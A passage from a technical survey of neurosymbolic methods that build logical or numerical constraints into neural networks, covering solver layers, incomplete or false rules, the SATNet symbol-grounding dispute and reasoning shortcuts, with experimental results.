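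MultiplexNet also learned to recognise digits without any labels, using only the fact that each set of four images showed two digits followed by their two-digit sum. It identified 97.5% of new digits correctly, but this is the average of the best five runs, because results depended heavily on the network's starting values.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) chooses among several allowed regions and then projects the output onto the chosen one. A second network estimates the distance from the raw output to each region, and the layer picks the nonempty region with the smallest estimate. A bad estimate can make the answer worse, but the output still satisfies the constraint because the projection always ends inside the chosen region. On a simple model of a moving object, the controllers were safe everywhere in the verified region, and their loss was about a third of an earlier method's.

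### Correcting outputs one at a time

Another approach fixes the outputs in a set order and adjusts each to fit those before it. CCN+ does this for true-or-false labels, as *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes. For example, a network might predict "cat" but not "animal", breaking the rule that every cat is an animal. To satisfy the rule, the layer adds "animal" if "cat" comes first in the order, or removes "cat" if "animal" comes first.

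Before training, the software also works out what the rules imply for earlier outputs. For example, if a requires c and b forbids c, then a and b can't both be true. The layer has to enforce this when it reaches the second of the two, because if both were true, no value of c would be allowed.

The disjunctive refinement layer extends the idea to numbers. Its predecessor, in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), handled only sets of linear inequalities that must all hold. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, allow any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". One of their examples has five numbers and three rules:

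- x₅ ≥ x₁
- x₅ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃
- x₅ ≤ x₄

If x₁ to x₄ are 1, 3, 6 and 8, x₅ must be between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8. The layer changes a raw value of 4 to 3 and a raw value of 5 to 6. The rules imply that x₁ ≤ x₄, and that x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄. The layer enforces these implied rules first, so an allowed value for x₅ always exists.

The layer moves each number as little as possible given the numbers before it, but the result may not be the nearest allowed point overall. A small error early in the order can also have a large effect later. If the first four numbers are 3, 3, 6 and 8, x₅ can be 3. If the network outputs 3.01 for x₁ instead, x₅ jumps to 6. HardNet's proof of approximation relies on corrections that enlarge errors by at most a constant factor, so it does not apply to this layer. The list of implied rules can also grow very long.

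Stoian and Giunchiglia added the layer to five models that generate artificial tables of data, such as patient records. Without the layer, more than half the generated rows broke a simple rule in 13 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and in five of the combinations every row did. The layer removed every violation. It also made the data more useful for training other models, raising their F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to 21.4%.

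### Building the rule into the weights

All the layers so far correct outputs when the network runs. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) instead uses a MaxSMT solver during training to find weights that make correction unnecessary, so the finished network contains no solver.

The required formula states that the rule holds for every input between the lowest and highest values in the training data. The optional formulas state that the predictions are close to the labels, at several levels of strictness. A solver can't handle these formulas for a whole network, so it sets only the weights of the last layer. Each training step has four parts:

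1. Calculate the range of values that each input to the last layer can take.
2. Move the last layer's weights along the gradient, and check whether the rule still holds for all values in those ranges. If it doesn't, use the MaxSMT solver to search for suitable weights nearby.
3. Save the network if it is the best so far on separate validation data.
4. Update the earlier layers by ordinary gradient descent.

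The last part can break the guarantee, so the network is saved before it. Some rules involve the input, such as a rule that a household's predicted expenses must not exceed its income. Extra connections copy the inputs these rules use directly to the last layer.

The guarantee covers all inputs within the stated ranges, but the calculated ranges can include combinations of values that no real input produces. The method may therefore reject weights that would obey the rule. Goyal and colleagues do not prove how closely the networks it accepts can approximate a function that obeys the rule.

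The household task shows that good test results don't guarantee that a network will always satisfy its constraints. The predictions of a network trained with a penalty satisfied the constraints for 93.5% of households. But when a verification program searched for small changes to each household's data that would cause a violation, it found such a change for 97% of households. It found none for DeepSaDe. However, DeepSaDe had a higher mean squared error (38.4 versus 30.5) and took about 28 hours to train, compared with four minutes for the network trained with a penalty.

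Another task shows that a network can always satisfy a constraint and still usually be wrong. The network had to read four handwritten digits whose sum was greater than 10. DeepSaDe satisfied this constraint every time but read all four digits correctly in only 6.6% of cases. A plain network satisfied it in 88% of cases and read all four correctly in 23.9%. The constraint excludes few wrong answers, since 9,003 of the 10,000 possible combinations satisfy it.

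The other task was to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, using 16 true-or-false outputs. Only 24 of the 65,536 possible outputs are valid rankings. A plain network almost never produced a valid ranking and was right 0.01% of the time. A network with a strong penalty always produced a valid ranking but was right 4.1% of the time, about the same as picking one of the 24 at random. DeepSaDe also always produced a valid ranking and was right 11.1% of the time.

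## What knowledge can be encoded, and what if it is incomplete or wrong?

A solver layer enforces only the rules it contains. Zhao and colleagues warn that CAffNet's guarantee does not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate. A robot can obey every constraint and still be unsafe if the designer left out a hazard. The solver's language determines which rules a designer can write.

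### Five languages for rules

| Language | Example rule | What it cannot express | What crosses the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex constraints | Two shares add up to at most 1 | Whole numbers, or choices such as "off or above a minimum speed" | Real numbers in both directions |
| Integer programmes | The selected items weigh at most 100 pounds | Products of unknowns, unless rewritten as linear inequalities | Costs (and sometimes constraint coefficients) go in, whole numbers come out |
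| Propositional logic | Red and green are never on together | Numbers and "for every" statements, except by writing out each case | One probability or truth value per statement |
| Probabilistic Datalog (Scallop) | A mother's mother is a grandmother | A relation that depends on its own negation | Facts with probabilities, in both directions |
| SMT theories (SMTLayer) | a + b = y | Probabilities, and formulas outside the theories the solver supports | Only true or false values, in both directions |

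Scallop adds probabilities to Datalog, a language of if-then rules. A Scallop rule can negate a relation only if the program can finish computing that relation first. For example, Scallop accepts the rule that a person who is neither a father nor a mother has no children, because all the parents can be worked out beforehand. It rejects the rule "something is true if nothing is true", an example from Li and colleagues, because applying the rule would make its own condition false.

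This restriction excludes some ordinary problems. Wang and colleagues could not write a Sudoku solver in Scallop without violating the restriction, and they say the puzzle about the three suspects violates it too. The 2023 version of Scallop can check "for all" rules, such as whether every person with a known father is also listed as that father's son or daughter. Wang and colleagues' statement that Scallop cannot handle quantifiers such as "for all" applies to an earlier version.

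SMTLayer has no such limit on negation, but its symbols and answers must all be true or false. Wang and colleagues list this as a major limitation, because rounding continuous values can reduce accuracy. Rounding can also cause large errors when numbers are encoded in binary. In four bits, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a network that gives them equal probability will give each bit a probability of about one half. Rounding each bit separately could then produce 0 or 15.

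A more expressive language is not always better. *From Specification to Architecture* (Hevapathige and Seneviratne, 2026) points out that if a language can express many scientific laws, there may be no algorithm that can always check whether its rules are well formed. The paper adds that experts still translate their knowledge into constraints by hand, with no formal check that the result matches the original theory.

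They also warn that when separate modules each enforce one constraint, the final output can still violate one of them. Suppose one module reduces (0.8, 0.7) to (0.55, 0.45) so that the sum is at most 1. If a second module then raises the first number to its minimum of 0.6, the sum becomes 1.05.

### Rules that leave several outputs allowed

Suppose a network can prescribe medicine A, medicine B, both or neither, and the only rule is that nobody may take both. The rule leaves the same three outputs for every patient, so the network must learn from the training data which of them helps which patient.

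The layer also needs a way to use what the network learns about this. SMTLayer has no parameters, so if several answers satisfied the formula, it would return whichever one the solver found. A designer could add the network's proposed prescription to the symbols, or use a layer that accepts preferences. An integer programme takes preferences as weights in its objective, and a semantic probabilistic layer takes them as probabilities.

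One rough measure of a rule's contribution is the number of yes-or-no questions it eliminates. Identifying one of four equally likely outputs takes two questions, and identifying one of three takes about 1.6, so the rule about A and B eliminates only 0.4. The sushi rule in the DeepSaDe experiment eliminated about 11.4 questions out of 16, but answering the remaining 4.6 depended on what the network had learned from the data.

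Numerical rules leave similar gaps. In *SLP-ProbHard*, Bekele and D'Oria (2026) predicted seven levels of river flow, from the flow a river exceeds 95% of the time to the flow it exceeds 5% of the time. The levels must be in order and can't be negative. For each level, the models also gave a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

In one version of the task, three methods satisfied all the rules exactly, but their ranges contained the true value only 82%, 65% and 63% of the time. The method that reached 82% corrected its outputs only after training, and it also had the lowest average prediction error. This differs from the Pinet result, where training with the correction helped. The test set had only 112 seasonal records from seven river basins in northern Italy.

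### Rules that are missing

Suppose nobody has written down the rule about A and B, and each patient in the training data has only one of two illnesses. The correct prescription is A for the first illness and B for the second. A network trained on these data may well prescribe both medicines to a patient with both illnesses, because no example shows that this is wrong. The network can learn the rule from data only if the data include patients for whom the rule changes the prescription.

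SATNet learns missing rules as logical clauses. Paulus, Rolínek and colleagues (2021), in *CombOptNet*, built a layer that learns them as the constraints of an integer programme:

minimise c · y, subject to Ay ≤ b, where y contains whole numbers

The list c contains the costs, and each row of A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. The layer can learn all three. An unmodified solver finds y in the forward pass. As with other discrete solvers, the true gradient is almost always zero, so the backward pass uses a substitute:

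1. Use the incoming gradient to find nearby whole-number answers that should lower the loss.
2. If constraints forbid such an answer, move them outwards, towards it.
3. If the constraints allow the answer but the solver chose another, move the nearest constraint inwards, towards the solver's choice, to exclude it. If the layer is also learning the costs, change them to favour the better answer.

In the medicine example, let each entry of y be 1 if the patient gets that medicine and 0 otherwise. The costs are the benefits with a minus sign, and for a patient with both illnesses they are −3 for A and −2 for B. The layer has to learn the number b in this constraint:

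y_A + y_B ≤ b

If b starts at 2.5, the solver returns both medicines, but the label is A alone. The constraint also allows A alone, so step 3 applies and training lowers b. Once b is below 2, the solver can no longer return both, so it returns A. If b starts at 0.5, the solver cannot return either medicine, and step 2 raises b until it reaches 1.

Training on a patient with only the first illness doesn't change b. If B would harm this patient, its cost is positive, so the solver already chooses A alone when b is 2.5, which matches the label. Even the right examples don't determine b exactly, because every value from 1 up to (but not including) 2 gives the same prescriptions. Paulus and colleagues note that, in general, more than one set of constraints can explain the data perfectly.

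They first tested the layer on random problems with 16 variables and between one and eight hidden constraints. The layer received 1,600 sets of costs, each with its best answer, and was told how many constraints to learn. When the variables could only be 0 or 1, it predicted the exact answer for new sets of costs with high accuracy. A version with a continuous solver did much worse because it often returned fractions that rounded to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell for both versions when each variable could be any whole number from −5 to 5.

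Another test compared the accuracy of a system that had to learn a rule with one that had the rule built in. The task was to match points on two photos of similar objects, such as the left wings of two aeroplanes. CombOptNet had to learn the matching constraints, while a specialised system was given them. CombOptNet matched 83.1% of points correctly with four points per photo and 76.1% with seven, compared with 84.3% and 76.5% for the specialised system. The loss is small, but the full dataset has more than 53,000 training pairs. Paulus and colleagues simplified the task by leaving out the relations between points. When the specialised system could also use these relations, it reached 79.8% on seven points.

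### Rules that hold only for some inputs

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and chooses one of five outputs: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers wrote nine rules for it, one of which is that it must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

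That rule excludes one of five outputs when an aircraft approaches head-on, and none in other situations. The network must still learn from data which of the four turns is best in a head-on approach, and it must rely entirely on data in situations that no rule covers.

Layers such as HardNet can handle conditional rules because their bounds may depend on the input. But someone must decide exactly where the condition begins. If "straight ahead" means within 3 degrees, the rule applies at 2.9 degrees but not at 3.1, although the danger is nearly the same. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, concedes that when no clear threshold exists, a hard constraint can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants.

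### A controlled test of partial knowledge

Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2021), in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, varied both the rules and the amount of data. Their task was to complete a Latin square, a grid in which no number appears twice in a row or column. The network received a partly filled grid and proposed one more entry. The researchers created the training examples by removing entries from completed squares one at a time.

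Some networks had no rules, some had only the row rule, and some had the rules for rows and columns. The rules entered training as a penalty, so the experiment tests the value of the knowledge and not of a solver layer:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (Cⱼ − fⱼ)²

Here fⱼ is the network's score for a possible entry, and Cⱼ is 0 if the entry immediately breaks a rule and 1 otherwise.

Even the full rules are incomplete in this form, because an entry can break no rule and still make the square impossible to finish. Suppose a 3 by 3 square has 1 and 2 in its top row and is otherwise empty. Writing 3 in the last cell of the second row breaks no rule. But the last cell of the top row must also be 3, and it is in the same column. The penalty still rewards the network for giving this entry a high score.

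One measure was how often the square could still be completed after the proposed entry. With 10,000 completed 7 by 7 squares, the network without rules did considerably better than a program that chose at random among entries that broke no rule. Adding the rules made the network worse, probably because it had already learned to avoid some dead ends, which the penalty treated as good entries. On 12 by 12 squares, where the same number of examples covers far less of the problem, the rules helped somewhat.

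The results changed when the training set was built from only 100 completed squares, which were taken apart many times to keep the set about as large. The network without rules did much worse than before. A network with only the row rule did about as well as choosing at random among entries that satisfied that rule, and a network with both rules did about as well as choosing at random among entries that satisfied both. When data were scarce, encoding one rule therefore helped, but less than encoding both.

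In a second test, the networks filled 500 empty squares from start to finish, with nothing to stop them from breaking the rules. The table adds the average row and column violations per square.

| Size | Random entries | No rules, 10,000 squares | Both rules, 10,000 squares | No rules, 100 squares | Both rules, 100 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 58 | 20 | 7 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 by 10 | 122 | 53 | 15 | 105 | 14 |
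| 12 by 12 | 176 | 109 | 52 | 146 | 37 |

With the rules, 100 squares were about as useful as 10,000, and more useful at the largest size. The rules also helped on 7 by 7 squares, where they had reduced success on the other measure. This measure counts only repeated numbers, which the rules directly discourage, while the other also counts entries that lead to a dead end. Filling a whole square also takes the network into positions unlike those in its training data, but the rules still apply there.

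A solver layer with the same two rules would prevent every repeated number, but it could reach a cell with no legal entry left. To avoid that, it would have to check at each step that the whole square could still be completed.

### What a false rule does

When a hard rule excludes the right answer, no amount of training data can make the network produce it. If the right output is (0.9, 0.6) but a false rule limits the sum to 1, the closest output the network can produce is (0.65, 0.35). A semantic probabilistic layer would give an excluded label a probability of zero, which makes the usual loss infinite. If the rule is instead a penalty in the loss, the data can still outweigh it.

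If a rule is usually true, Scallop can give it a probability. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the rule that a daughter of a person's grandmother is that person's mother has 90% confidence. A hard rule would wrongly identify the person's aunts on that side of the family as their mother.

A false rule can also do damage without causing a single wrong answer. Suppose a programmer writes y = a + b + 2 instead of y = a + b, and the images show only the digits 1 to 9. The network can fit every label by reading each digit as one too low. For example, it reads a 3 and a 5 as 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 + 2 gives the correct sum, 8. All the sums are right, but every symbol is wrong, and another program that used these readings would fail. (Correct rules can also permit wrong readings, but here the false rule requires them.)

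Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found signs of this in existing benchmarks. They compared networks trained through Scallop with Gemini, a general-purpose model that supplied symbols to the same kind of program without being trained on the task. When only Scallop's final answer was right, they checked whether its symbols were also right.

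| Task | Share of these cases with correct symbols |
|---|---|
| Family relations in short stories | 0% |
| Plant species from photos of leaves | 16% |
| Questions about pictures of simple objects | 14% |

In one of the stories, Gemini extracted the correct facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer. The trained network output an invented fact, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then derived the right answer. On the leaf task, the program identified the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The best trained system scored 31 percentage points higher than the best untrained model. However, in the cases people checked against the photos, they disagreed with 58.8% of Scallop's edge readings and 60.0% of its shape readings.

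These percentages don't apply to Scallop's answers in general, because Stein and colleagues selected cases where Gemini had failed. Some of the errors come from rules that ignore a misread object rather than from false rules. Stein and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the rules, so the study can't show how much harm a given mistake does. It does show that a high score is poor evidence that the rules are right, because training can adapt the symbols to the rules' faults.

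*A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025), a paper on abductive learning, notes that real rule sets are typically incomplete and that learning can fail even with perfect optimisation. A better optimiser may even lower accuracy when the rules are poor, because it makes the network follow them more closely.

Rules that contradict one another leave no allowed output. CombOptNet's output is then undefined, though Paulus and colleagues report that training soon moves the constraints far enough apart to allow an answer. CAffNet's guarantee assumes that an allowed point exists, and a semantic probabilistic layer would have to divide by zero. SMTLayer's MaxSMT version doesn't solve the problem either, because it can drop some of the network's predictions but none of the rules.

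Before training, a solver can detect rules that contradict each other for every input and return an unsatisfiable core that lists them. Conflicts that arise only for some inputs are harder to find. For example, a minimum speed on motorways and a maximum speed near obstacles conflict only when there is an obstacle on a motorway.

### Rules about raw data

The collision-avoidance rule is easy to write because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A rule that a car must brake for pedestrians is much harder to write, because no formula over pixels defines a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this gap between the objects in a problem and the numbers in a network.

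They also point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore often write rules about small regions around the training examples, such as "changing each pixel slightly must not change the answer much". This rule limits the effect of small pixel changes but doesn't define what the picture shows.

The braking rule depends on a symbol set by a network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds 98 of 100 pedestrians, the rule makes the car brake for those 98. For the other two, the symbol is false, so the solver finds no violation whatever the car does. The guarantee covers only the step from symbol to action, so it doesn't prevent errors in the step from picture to symbol.

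Sometimes the picture doesn't contain the information the rule needs. In Stein and colleagues' study, people's judgements of leaf texture agreed hardly better than chance, scoring 0.05 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The texture rule came from a forestry database and may be correct for a leaf in the hand, but a photo often can't show whether the leaf is smooth or glossy.

Engineers can train the detector on direct labels for each symbol, but Wang and colleagues warn that such labels may be too expensive to collect and hard to keep consistent when the rules change. They propose training the detector through the solver instead, using only the final answers, so that the rules help determine what each symbol comes to mean.

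## Does the network learn the intended symbols?

Training a detector through a solver gives its symbols the intended meaning only if no other meaning produces the same final answers. In many tasks another meaning does, and checking the answers can't show which one the detector learned.

Van Krieken and colleagues' task with two images, each a 0 or a 1, is a small example. Its rule is exclusive-or: the answer is 1 if exactly one of the two symbols is 1. The training data contain only the answers. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

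| Images show | Correct answer | Network reads | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right even though all eight readings are wrong. The table covers every possible input, so more examples wouldn't help. A better optimiser wouldn't either, because the loss is already at its minimum. More than half of the independent models in the experiment learned exactly this swap.

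A network that takes in both images at once can get every answer right in more ways. It can label "0 and 0" correctly or as "1 and 1", since both give the answer 0, and it has two such choices for each of the other three pairs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways, 15 of them with wrong symbols. A single classifier that takes in one image at a time can only label the digits correctly, swap them, or always output the same symbol. Always outputting the same symbol makes every answer 0, which is wrong for "0 and 1" and "1 and 0", so only the correct labeling and the swap get every answer right.

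### The dispute over SATNet

Researchers call the task of learning the right grounding the symbol grounding problem. In 2019, Wang, Donti and colleagues seemed to solve a hard case of it with SATNet. An image network read 81 pictures of handwritten digits, with 0 for an empty cell, and SATNet had to learn the rules of Sudoku and fill in the board. It completed 63.2% of 1,000 new boards. They put the maximum at 74.8%, the chance that a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy reads all of the roughly 36 given digits correctly.

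*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023, first presented in 2020) found that the training code leaked labels for the given digits. The code compared all 81 output cells with the solved board, including the given cells, which SATNet passes through unchanged. The loss therefore trained the image network directly on the correct labels for the given digits, as in ordinary digit classification. The extra comparison has no effect when puzzles are presented as text, because the given cells are always right.

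They repeated the experiment from ten random starting points, with the original code and with the given cells left out of the loss:

| Puzzles | Boards solved, original code | Boards solved, given cells left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Pictures | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Without the leaked labels, the image network never learned to read digits better than chance. Even with them, eight of the ten runs failed completely, which explains the low average of 11.9%. In the two successful runs, SATNet started solving boards only after the image network had learned to read digits. The result for text puzzles still holds, but the result for pictures came from two separate skills, one of which, reading digits, was learned from digit labels.

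Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the method. Their training data have labels only for the empty cells, so nothing can leak. These labels still carry information about the pictures. A row contains each digit once, so its pictures must show the digits that its labels lack. But SATNet has to know the rules to use this, and it has to read the pictures to learn the rules. Topan and colleagues break the circle in three steps:

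1. Sort the digit images into nine groups by appearance, without labels, and train a small image network to reproduce the groups.
2. Keep that network fixed and train SATNet on the groups, with a loss that also works out which group is which digit.
3. Fix the matching and train both parts together with the usual loss.

For every group i and digit j, the loss in step 2 compares the cells where SATNet puts group i with the cells where the labels put digit j:

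match(i, j) = exp(−error between the two)

A perfect match scores 1 and a poor one scores close to 0. The loss falls as each group comes to match a digit well.

The repaired system solved 62.8% of boards, or 64.8% with an extra layer that adjusts the readings before they reach SATNet. With labels for the given digits, SATNet solved 66.5% and 67.6%, respectively. So the repair recovers nearly all the benefit of the leaked labels, at least for digits. A program can sort digits by appearance with about 95% accuracy, and the method needs roughly 88%, but 4 of 10 runs of the sorting program fell below that. The method also needs the number of groups, nine, in advance. Topan and colleagues also fixed the failures that Chang and colleagues saw in runs with leaked labels, partly by correcting an error in SATNet's GPU code.

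### When wrong symbols fit every label

SATNet failed on pictures although better readings would have lowered its loss. The exclusive-or swap is harder to fix because the loss is already as low as it can get. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the name "reasoning shortcut" for such cases. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a reading of the symbols that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true symbols.

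Their main example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on when pedestrians are in the road. Shortcuts also make explanations misleading, since the car would report stopping for a light that isn't there. Richards and colleagues connect a shortcut on an image task called Pathfinder with greater vulnerability to attack.

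Whether a task has shortcuts depends on a count. Let g be the true symbols, α(g) the symbols the network reads, and β the rules that turn symbols into an answer. A mapping α fits the labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The intended mapping, α(g) = g, always fits. Any other mapping that fits and that the network can learn is a shortcut. Better rules or more varied data can therefore remove shortcuts, as can a network design or extra loss term that excludes some mappings.

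*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the subject, shows how much the training data matter. If the training set for digit addition has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a classifier could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Also adding 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

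According to a theorem that the overview takes from Bortolotti and colleagues, any network that fits the labels perfectly learns the correct symbols if the intended mapping is the only one that fits. The theorem assumes that the rules are correct, each input shows one set of symbols, and each set of symbols has one answer. It also requires the reasoning layer to become less certain of its answer when the network divides its probability between sets of symbols with different answers, a condition that DeepProbLog meets. The theorem covers only combinations of symbols that occur in the training data, and it assumes unlimited examples.

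A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never predicting P. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from learning a wrong mapping. For example, a network trained mostly on the rule "every cat is an animal" could obey it by never labeling anything a cat.

Systems that learn their rules can go wrong in even more ways. The overview describes a system that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but is never trained on an even digit followed by an odd one. It could learn to read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in the training data, but gives −1 instead of 1 when an even digit comes before an odd one. Labelling the symbols therefore doesn't guarantee that the system learns the right rule.

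### Why pairs of identical digits are enough

SMTLayer could learn to add all digits from pairs of identical ones because one classifier, f, reads both images. If f gives every image of the digit d the same value, a correct sum requires:

f(d) + f(d) = 2d, so f(d) = d

Each digit's value follows from its own pairs, without help from the others.

A real classifier may read some images of a digit differently from others. If it read half of the 3s as 2 and half as 4, some pairs of 3s would still add up to 6. To see how much this matters, let e be the share of images of d that it misreads, and pick the two images independently:

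- With probability (1 − e)², it reads both correctly and the sum is right.
- With probability 2e(1 − e), it misreads exactly one, and the sum is always wrong.
- With probability e², it misreads both. The errors can cancel, but not if both images get the same wrong value. There are nine wrong values, so the probability of that is at least e²/9.

The share of wrong sums is therefore at least 2e(1 − e) + e²/9, which is zero only if e is zero. If 2% of the sums are wrong, e can be at most about 1%.

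The derivation depends on the shared classifier. With separate classifiers for the two positions, the left one could label the digits 1 to 8 one too high and the right one label them one too low, so that two 3s become 4 and 2, which still add up to 6. Training on all pairs of digits prevents this, because the left classifier would have to add the same amount to every digit and the right one subtract it, and any amount except zero pushes some digit outside the range from 0 to 9. Even then, a network that processes both images together could report the two digits in the wrong order.

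Kaifu Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a general version of the result in 2023 for one classifier that reads k symbols, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues restates it. The result requires that the rule never give the same answer for k copies of one value as for k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, but exclusive-or does not, because "0 and 0" and "1 and 1" have the same answer, so a network can get every answer right and every symbol wrong. For rules that meet the condition, the symbol error is at most roughly proportional to the kth root of the answer error. The number of examples the proof requires for a symbol error of ε grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ, so the guarantee is weak for long sums. With k = 4, the proof requires at least 16 times as many examples to halve the symbol error.

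Passing the test is also not enough if the data has no examples with repeated symbols. Addition passes the test, but the training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 still had a shortcut.

### Looking for shortcuts before and after training

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. Its data include the true symbols, so researchers can train a network on answers alone and then check what it learned. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1-scores, where 1 is perfect.

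| Task | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two even or two odd digits | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Comparing patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Choosing safe actions in simulated traffic | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In the addition task, DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digits. Bortolotti and colleagues measure this as "collapse", the share of possible symbols that the network never uses. Low collapse doesn't prove that the symbols are right, because a network that swaps 0 and 1 still uses both.

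They also tested the ambulance problem by changing the traffic rules after training. DeepProbLog's score for the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A plain network, which has no explicit rules to replace, fell from 0.93 to 0.47. The best score under the new rules, 0.81, came from a network built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, although its symbols scored only 0.43. Wrong symbols probably account for part of DeepProbLog's drop, but because every model's score fell, these results don't show how much.

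The suite also includes countrss, a program that counts the mappings that fit the labels. It can do this before a network is trained, because it writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions. With three true-or-false symbols and complete training data, 6 mappings fit the rule "all three are true", one for each order of the symbols. Exclusive-or allows 24, because a network can also flip any two symbols without changing the answer. Both counts include the intended mapping. With a single training example, the count for exclusive-or rises to 192.

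Counting requires much more computation as the number of symbols grows, so countrss uses approximate counts for harder tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* examines how much computation it takes to check whether any shortcut exists. One quick warning sign is a pair of values that can be swapped in a mapping without changing any answer, like 0 and 1 in exclusive-or, which the overview credits to Takemura and colleagues (2026). Other shortcuts may exist even if there is no such pair.

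### How well the remedies work

Processing each input separately is the simplest remedy for shortcuts where it applies. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on complete data for digit addition and kept only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 82.9% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut when one network processed both images together, but none had when the network processed them separately. The same change removed every shortcut from exclusive-or with three symbols, where swapping 0 and 1 changes the answer. It can't remove the shortcut with two symbols, where the swap leaves the answer unchanged. It is also harder to apply to a street scene, because the system must first find the separate objects.

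The next experiment used separate reading throughout but only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. Swapping odd and even digits can then leave every sum unchanged, as in 4 + 8 = 3 + 9. The researchers tried three additions to training. Reconstruction makes a second network redraw the image from the symbols, which is hard if a 3 and a 5 share a symbol. A spreading term rewards the network for using all symbols equally often. The third addition provides direct labels for some symbols. The table shows the symbol F1-score in per cent for DeepProbLog, for a probabilistic penalty called semantic loss, and for logic tensor networks (LTN), which use fuzzy logic.

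| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spreading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Some labels and spreading | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, answer accuracy was between 85.1% and 99.3%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed that the networks almost completely failed to learn the intended symbols. No single remedy worked reliably. Reconstruction can't detect swapped symbols if each digit still has its own symbol, and labeling only a few digits still lets the network assign the wrong symbols to the others. The combinations of remedies worked well for DeepProbLog and LTN but not for semantic loss, which predicts its answers with a separate neural layer and so depends less on its symbols.

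Training on several tasks at once had a larger effect. With only three digit pairs for training, all three systems scored 0.0% on symbols when they learned sums alone, between 37.6% and 78.1% when they learned products alone, and at least 98.3% when they learned both. A sum and a product together determine two digits, but not which is which. A classifier trained on both operations with the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, could therefore still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, although the overview says these pairs leave only the intended reading. Adding a pair that links the two, such as 4 and 2, would rule this out.

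The tasks must jointly constrain the network to the intended symbols. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, DeepProbLog learned good symbols for one task but lost them on the next, because a shortcut fitted both the new data and the old examples still included in training.

Engineers can sometimes add a rule instead, though no sensible rule exists for addition. For example, they can add the rule that red and green lights are never on together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule when someone crosses in front of a green light. The data must contain such scenes, and the overview lists no experiment that measures how well this works.

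Labels remain the most dependable remedy, so recent methods are designed to use fewer of them. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a few labelled examples of each symbol define a prototype, a central point in the network's internal representation, and the network classifies new images by their distance from these prototypes. If images of the same symbol form clear clusters, this leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every example would. Topan and colleagues' method relies on similar clusters but uses no labels for the pictures. General-purpose image models could also supply labels, but according to the overview, they still get some basic visual concepts wrong.

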